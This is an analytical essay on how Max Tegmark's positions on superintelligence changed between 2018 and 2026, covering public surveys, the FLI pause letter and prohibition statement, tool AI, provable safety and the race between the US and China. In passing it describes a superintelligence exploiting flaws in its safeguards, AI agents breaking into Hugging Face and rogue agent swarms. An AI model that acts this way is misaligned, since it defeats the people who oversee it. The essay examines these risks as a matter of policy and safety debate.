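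Tegmark's test for low technology also applies to high technology. In a comment on Diana's *Find out where you Stand on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a reader named Phil Tanny objected that powers capable of crashing civilisation need "a perfect record of management sustained forever". "Perfect" is too strong, but even small risks add up. A civilisation that faced a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction each year from its own inventions would probably be extinct within 700 years, far sooner than one that faced only natural risks. Tegmark could answer that life spread across many planets would be much harder to wipe out. Spreading out would protect against most disasters, but a hostile superintelligence could presumably follow people to other planets.

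### What people wanted in 2017 and 2025

Tegmark said an FLI opinion poll had found that "most people actually want us to build superintelligence". He said respondents agreed most on helping life spread into the cosmos, less on who should be in charge, and not at all on what role humans should have. He was amused that some wanted only machines in charge.

*Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) gives the answers of the first 14,866 people to take a survey on FLI's website that accompanied his book. The question about superintelligence was fair enough, with one sentence on how machines might amplify human intelligence and another on the fear that they might end up controlling people. But the respondents had chosen to take part, and many had presumably come because they were reading *Life 3.0* or already followed FLI, so they were not "most people" in the ordinary sense. The Future of Life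 Institute's *FLI 2017 Annual Report* (2018) credits the book's surveys with "high engagement from our readers".

Readers of a popular science book about superintelligence are probably keener on it than other people are. In June 2018 the Center for the Governance of AI (2019) surveyed a representative sample of Americans and found more support for AI among those who were wealthy, educated, male or experienced with technology. A survey answered by 15,000 enthusiasts would give a very precise estimate of enthusiasts' views, but its size wouldn't correct for this kind of bias.

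Eight years later, FLI commissioned a more conventional survey of 2,000 American adults. FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported the fast, unregulated development they saw happening.

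The two surveys can't show that the public changed its mind, because they put different questions to different groups. FLI asked visitors to its website in 2017 whether they wanted superintelligence to exist, and asked Americans in 2025 on what conditions anyone should develop it. The same person could answer "yes" to the first and "not until it's safe" to the second without changing their mind. Tegmark took roughly that position in his TED talk.

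Caution was also common before the talk. *Poll Shows Strong Support for AI Regulation* (Scherer, 2017) describes an April 2017 poll of 2,200 Americans in which 71% supported national regulation of AI and only 4% strongly opposed it. Two comparable polls by Monmouth University provide better evidence of a change. In 2015, 44% of Americans were at least somewhat worried that AI could one day threaten humanity's existence, and by 2023 the figure was 55%. The increase was real but modest, much smaller than a swing from wanting superintelligence to rejecting it.

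Tegmark has drawn more from both of FLI's surveys than they support. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes him as saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have got this figure by subtracting the 5% who want it as quickly as possible from 100%, which counts everyone who was unsure as an opponent. The 64% figure is lower but much easier to defend.

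### Is it naive to ask?

In *When Machines Run Amok*, published in the *Wall Street Journal*, Frank Rose (2017) called the whole idea of inviting the public to choose naive. He also complained that Tegmark neither refutes nor champions most of his scenarios, which makes the exercise "seem divorced from reality", and that the website for the debate, which hosted the survey, was full of promotional material for the book.

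The complaint that Tegmark doesn't take sides is fair for the book but not for the talk, where he did pick a future. His defence against the charge of naivety, in an FLI podcast about the book, was that people "almost inadvertently obsess about gloomy stuff" and need positive visions to work out what society they want. That explains why imagining positive futures might be good for people, but not how it would affect what companies build.

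The public can influence the future without designing it. Voters did not write the treaties against biological and chemical weapons, but public horror at those weapons made the treaties easier for governments to sign. People who disagree about the ideal society may still agree about which futures to rule out, and hardly anyone would vote for the "conquerors" or "zookeeper" scenarios, in which AI gets rid of humans or keeps them like zoo animals. If the public never discusses which future it wants, the people building AI will decide.

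Rose still has a point. A company that would rather wait may go ahead, whatever the public prefers, because it expects a rival to. Public opinion can change that only if governments turn it into rules that bind all competitors, and a survey on a book's website is far from producing such rules.

FLI kept working on positive visions after the talk. In 2018, according to Diana, its mission still included "developing optimistic visions of the future", and Tegmark later discussed the value of such visions in 80,000 Hours' *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work*. In 2022 FLI ran a worldbuilding contest in which teams described a hopeful 2045 where AGI had existed for at least five years. They had to give a timeline of how the world got there and explain how AGI had stayed safe. This was a clear improvement on the 2017 survey, which let people choose a future without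 asking how it could be achieved.

By October 2025 Tegmark was aiming for a different future. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), he says that instead of superintelligence, most people want AI tools they can control, for jobs such as curing cancer and eliminating traffic accidents. No scenario in his book quite matches this. The egalitarian utopia comes close, since it has advanced technology and no superintelligence, but it depends on nobody wanting to build one. In 2025 several of the world's richest companies wanted to, and "1984" is the only one of the twelve scenarios in which a government stops them.

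## Can superintelligence be steered, or should it not be built?

In his 2018 TED talk, Tegmark's plan for steering superintelligence was to win the "wisdom race", which people can do by gaining wisdom faster or by slowing the technology down. Nearly all his advice was about gaining wisdom, and he did not ask governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Since 2023 he has mostly campaigned to slow the technology down.

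More than 1,000 AI researchers and industry leaders had signed the Asilomar principles by the time of the talk, but the three Tegmark picked out do little to steer a superintelligence. Avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons would restrict what people build, but not superintelligence itself. Sharing the wealth matters once AI has succeeded. Only the call for more safety research directly concerns steering, and Tegmark argued for it by asking who had ever had a computer crash, to which many people raised their hands. Crashes are a good reason to make software reliable, but reliable software could still do harm by succeeding at its task, as people did when they drove the West African black rhino to extinction.

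Tegmark also wanted people to stop relying on learning from mistakes. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed in *Tegmark's Book of Foom* (Hanson, 2017), his review of *Life 3.0*. He argued that technology has mostly advanced gradually, so it has usually made sense to wait for concrete problems before working to prevent more of them. Tegmark accepts this for technology in general. He makes an exception for AGI, but this depends on the first serious mistake being irreversible, and many AI mistakes are not. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and people could still investigate what had gone wrong. But surviving the mistakes of today's systems is weak evidence that people would survive those of a much more capable one.

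### A rocket has no goals

Tegmark used Apollo 11 as his example of getting things right the first time, but the Apollo program also relied partly on the strategy he wanted to replace, learning from mistakes, after a fatal fire in 1967.

A bigger problem with the analogy is that a rocket doesn't pursue goals, so it won't try to defeat its safeguards. A superintelligence whose goals differed from its designers' might search for a weakness they had missed. Tegmark later made this point himself, telling a reader that a superhuman mind might actively exploit flaws in whatever was meant to keep it aligned.

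Still, the Apollo analogy also supports delaying superintelligence, which Tegmark did not propose in 2018. Safety engineers can postpone a launch. NASA would not have sent three men to the Moon without a plan for bringing them back, and nobody would have called it Luddite for waiting until it had one.

Value alignment is supposed to remove the conflict between people and machines. Making machines understand human goals now looks easier than making them adopt or retain those goals. To predict text well, a language model has to model the goals of the people who wrote it, as Tegmark noted in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024). But a machine could understand people's goals without sharing them, just as poachers understood rhinos well enough to find and kill them.

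A machine has to care about human goals to adopt them. Tegmark complains that most alignment work has trained models not to say bad things, rather than training them not to want bad things, which he compares to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. Retaining the goals is even harder if the machine keeps redesigning itself, because every new version has to keep them.

The *Publishers Weekly* reviewer objected that Tegmark wants to control machines he thinks almost uncontrollable. Friendly AI offers a way round this objection, because a machine that shares people's values doesn't need controlling. But its designers must get those values right before they switch it on, with little chance of correcting them later. Tegmark has since moved towards a simpler answer, that people shouldn't build a superintelligence until they can control it.

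### From a pause to a prohibition

In March 2023 FLI published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Tegmark told US senators in *Written Statement of Dr Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* that more than 30,000 people had signed it. The pause was meant to give institutions, knowledge of the risks and safety tools time to catch up, but the AI companies carried on. Tegmark still wanted to win the wisdom race, but now by holding the technology back. He saw a coordinated global pause as the only chance because safety research was not keeping up, according to *Summary: The case for halting AI development*, an account of a podcast he recorded just before the letter came out.

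Tegmark gave a second TED talk later that year. Video Highlight's *How to Keep AI Under Control* summarises him as saying that things had gone even worse than he had warned five years earlier, and that he was surprised by how little governments had done to regulate AI companies. The title contrasts with his 2018 talk, in which he argued against trying to keep a superintelligence under human control.

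By October 2024, Tegmark was calling the competition between the United States and China to build AGI a "suicide race", the term he used in *The Hopium Wars*. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in a suicide race both sides lose massively if either finishes. He thought the competition was a suicide race because people were closer to building AGI than to working out how to align or control it.

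On 22 October 2025, FLI launched the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do so safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The statement eventually collected more than 70,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

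Stuart Russell, who also signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. He is partly right, but a conditional ban is still a ban until somebody meets the conditions. One of those conditions, public buy-in, is political, and even a perfectly safe machine might not meet it.

The statement is also vague about what it would prohibit. FLI's press release defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks, while the definition on the statement's website is *essentially all* cognitive tasks. The difference matters after a year in which AI solved hundreds of open mathematics problems. An OpenAI employee declined to sign partly because nobody agrees on a definition and partly because a prohibition might drive development into secrecy. Tegmark answers that experts and legislators can settle the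 wording once there is political will for a ban. That is a fair defence of a petition, but it doesn't address the worry about secrecy.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the two conditions. It also demands an off-switch for powerful AI systems, forbids designs that let them improve themselves autonomously, and calls human control "non-negotiable". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement of shared principles on AI*, a coalition drafted the declaration's 33 principles in workshops and ratified them in New Orleans. By December 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed.

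Tegmark's recent interviews are gloomier than the talk. InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей із ролі головних* (2026) reports an October conversation with the physicist Brian Keating, in which Tegmark described superintelligence as a new species, able to maintain its complexity and copy itself. This is almost exactly how his book defines life. In 2017 he used that definition to count machines as the next stage of life, and now he uses it to ask why people should agree to stop being in charge. People keep horses because they like them or find them useful, he said, but destroy ants that get in the way. At the end of October, according to L'Italiano's *«L'Ai è già fuori controllo». L'allarme di Tegmark, fisico del MIT* (2026), he told the newspaper *Corriere della Sera* that AI was already out of control and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, were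 trapped. In November he discussed rogue swarms of AI agents on FLI's own podcast, in *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control*.

### How much he changed his mind

Tegmark's reasoning about timing has mostly stayed the same since 2018, when he said that people might get only one chance with AGI and should be ready for it. He has since come to believe that AGI is closer than he had thought and alignment further away. Anyone who accepts the talk's argument and those two beliefs should want to delay AGI. Tegmark has not given up on AGI altogether. In *The Hopium Wars*, he writes that if beneficial AGI takes another couple of decades, "it will be worth the wait".

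His destination for AI has changed more. At TED he hoped for a superintelligence that people could trust without controlling it. The 2025 statement requires superintelligence to be controllable. A friendly AI that nobody could switch off would fail that test and break several principles of the declaration. The declaration answers his old worry about enslaving a superior mind by opposing the design of AI systems that deserve to be treated as persons. It offers much less on Lord Acton's warning that power corrupts, beyond opposing AI monopolies.

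It is hard to show that the TED talk influenced any of these campaigns. Prince Harry's comment on the statement, that progress depends on "how wisely we steer", could have come from the talk, but steering is a common metaphor. FLI's role is much clearer. It published the 2023 letter, launched the 2025 statement and began a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026. Some results of its work have little to do with superintelligence. In March 2026, FLI announced that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI.

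### Tools instead of superintelligence

Tegmark's alternative to racing is "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. He thinks it could deliver almost everything people are excited about, including new medicines and safer roads. Companies could sell any tool that met national safety standards, with stricter standards for more dangerous tools. AGI could not be sold until it met those standards, just as a new drug cannot be sold until regulators approve it.

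Tegmark wants a numerical safety standard for AGI. Regulators expect a jet engine to have less than a 0.0001% chance of failing per hour, and a nuclear reactor to have less than a 0.0001% chance of meltdown per year. But engineers can run thousands of engines and count the failures. Nobody can test AGI that way, because its first failure might be too catastrophic to allow another test.

This is why Tegmark is interested in mathematical proof. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro argue that the only way to guarantee control of AGIs is to build ones that provably meet human requirements, and that this will soon be feasible. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, he conjectures that the more intelligent a neural network is, the larger the share of its knowledge that people can extract and check. If so, a superintelligence might be easier to control than today's models. His team was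 using the approach to verify the messaging app Signal.

A messaging app is a good place to start with formal proof because people can write down fairly precisely what it should do, but nobody has a comparable specification for "does not harm humanity". One critic of *The Hopium Wars* argued that proofs could make software much more secure but could never rule out every way a program might threaten the outside world. Even a physical lock is difficult to prove secure, and two researchers have a bet, due to be settled in 2027, on whether formal proof can produce three locks that nobody can open illegitimately.

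When a reader asked whether tool AI was safer than other AI, Tegmark answered that he had defined it as controllable, and that companies would have to demonstrate this before release. The reader then objected that "tool AI" was just a confusing new name for controllable AI. The reader is right about the name, because most people expect a tool to do nothing until asked, while Tegmark's definition includes agents that act on their own as long as people can control them. But shifting the burden of proof to companies is a substantive policy, and it may be stricter than "full steam ahead with tool AI" suggests. No developer has given a quantitative guarantee for a large language model, so regulators would have to decide how many existing products are safe enough to sell without one.

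Another reader warned that tools can help build things that are not tools, and that a single query could get a harmless "superassistant" to write catastrophic code. Tegmark answered that reasonable standards would presumably ban unrestricted superassistants and allow more limited ones. Such standards would be hard to enforce because the most useful assistants are those that write software, including software for building better AI.

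### Who should get there first

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants careful developers to lead. He proposed what he called an entente, in a passage that Tegmark attacks in *The Hopium Wars*. A coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer to share the benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually its rivals would be better off joining than competing.

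According to Tegmark, supporters of the entente agree that AGI could take over, and simply predict that they won't lose control of it. How much that prediction matters becomes clearer with some invented numbers. Suppose a government scores the outcomes like this: 100 if it builds AGI first and controls it, 20 if its rival does, 60 if both sides stick to tools, and 0 if either side loses control. Suppose also that two racers are equally likely to win. The government's average score then depends on how likely the winner is to stay in control:

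| What happens | 90% chance of control | 10% chance of control |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides stop | 60 | 60 |
| The government races alone | 90 | 10 |
| The rival races alone | 18 | 2 |
| Both sides race | 54 | 6 |

If the chance of control is 90%, the government does better by racing whatever its rival does. An agreement to stop would then need strict enforcement, because each side could gain by cheating. If the chance is only 10%, the race is what Tegmark calls a suicide race, and cheating would be foolish because it would cut the government's score from 60 to 10.

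Even then, a government that is sure its rival will race scores 6 by racing and only 2 by stopping. Stopping unilaterally would be better only if the rival, with no competitor, became careful enough to raise its chance of control above 30%. Tegmark quotes the film *WarGames*, in which a computer concludes that "the only winning move is not to play". A reader corrected him, saying that the winning move is agreement.

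The score of 20 for a rival's victory may be too generous. Another reader suspected that Amodei considers permanent authoritarian rule much more likely than extinction. A third pointed out that the chance of such rule is the chance that people keep control of AGI, multiplied by the chance of tyranny if they do. Two people who both put the chance of tyranny under human control at 70% can therefore disagree widely about the overall risk. Someone who thinks people have a 90% chance of keeping control would put it at 63%, while someone who thinks they have a 10% chance would put it at 7%.

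Tegmark replied that building AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it would be crazy even for someone who fears tyranny more. Both superpowers could keep developing controllable tools, and nuclear deterrence would still discourage either from trying to conquer the other. This is a good answer to the fear that a foreign dictatorship will win the race, but it does little to address the fear of tyranny at home, because a would-be dictator also needs controllable AI.

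Amodei has changed his position too, and now wants developers to slow down as well as steer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) calls for laws that would require independent testing and limit how quickly companies can use new models to build better ones. The essay is a sequel to what Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes as a September call for a slowdown. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed people could build AI safely.

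Amodei believes that a careful company can influence others, because they copy practices that attract staff and customers. This works best for the company in the lead, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. As a first step, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls the delay very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

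The delay shows that a company in the race still has some freedom to slow down, but it may not gain much time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He expects more from Amodei's proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research, which might delay full automation of that research by about two months. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

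### Two camps or two plans

In October 2025 Tegmark divided people who work on AI safety into two camps, those who want to "race to superintelligence safely" and those who don't want to race. He had personally invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign the statement on superintelligence, but none did. Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis had all signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, so the new statement revealed a disagreement that the earlier one hadn't.

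Many readers disliked being asked which side they were on. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply by someone pessimistic about alignment, proposes discussing two plans instead: stopping the race through international coordination, and making superintelligence go well even if the race continues. People can support both. Far more money goes into coping with the race than into stopping it, so even someone with little faith in a treaty might do more good by working on one. The writer feared that talk of camps would make such people less willing to say so.

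Most researchers' work is better described as plans, but those plans conflict more than the reply implies. A researcher who joins a leading company to make its models safer may also help it stay ahead, and so speed up the race that others are trying to stop. Tegmark is right that people have to take a position on that conflict.

Tegmark's camps fit less well a year later. He had associated the racing camp with voluntary commitments and its opponents with binding safety standards, but Amodei now wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China. If China refuses and seems determined to race, he wants the United States to resume building as slowly as it can without losing.
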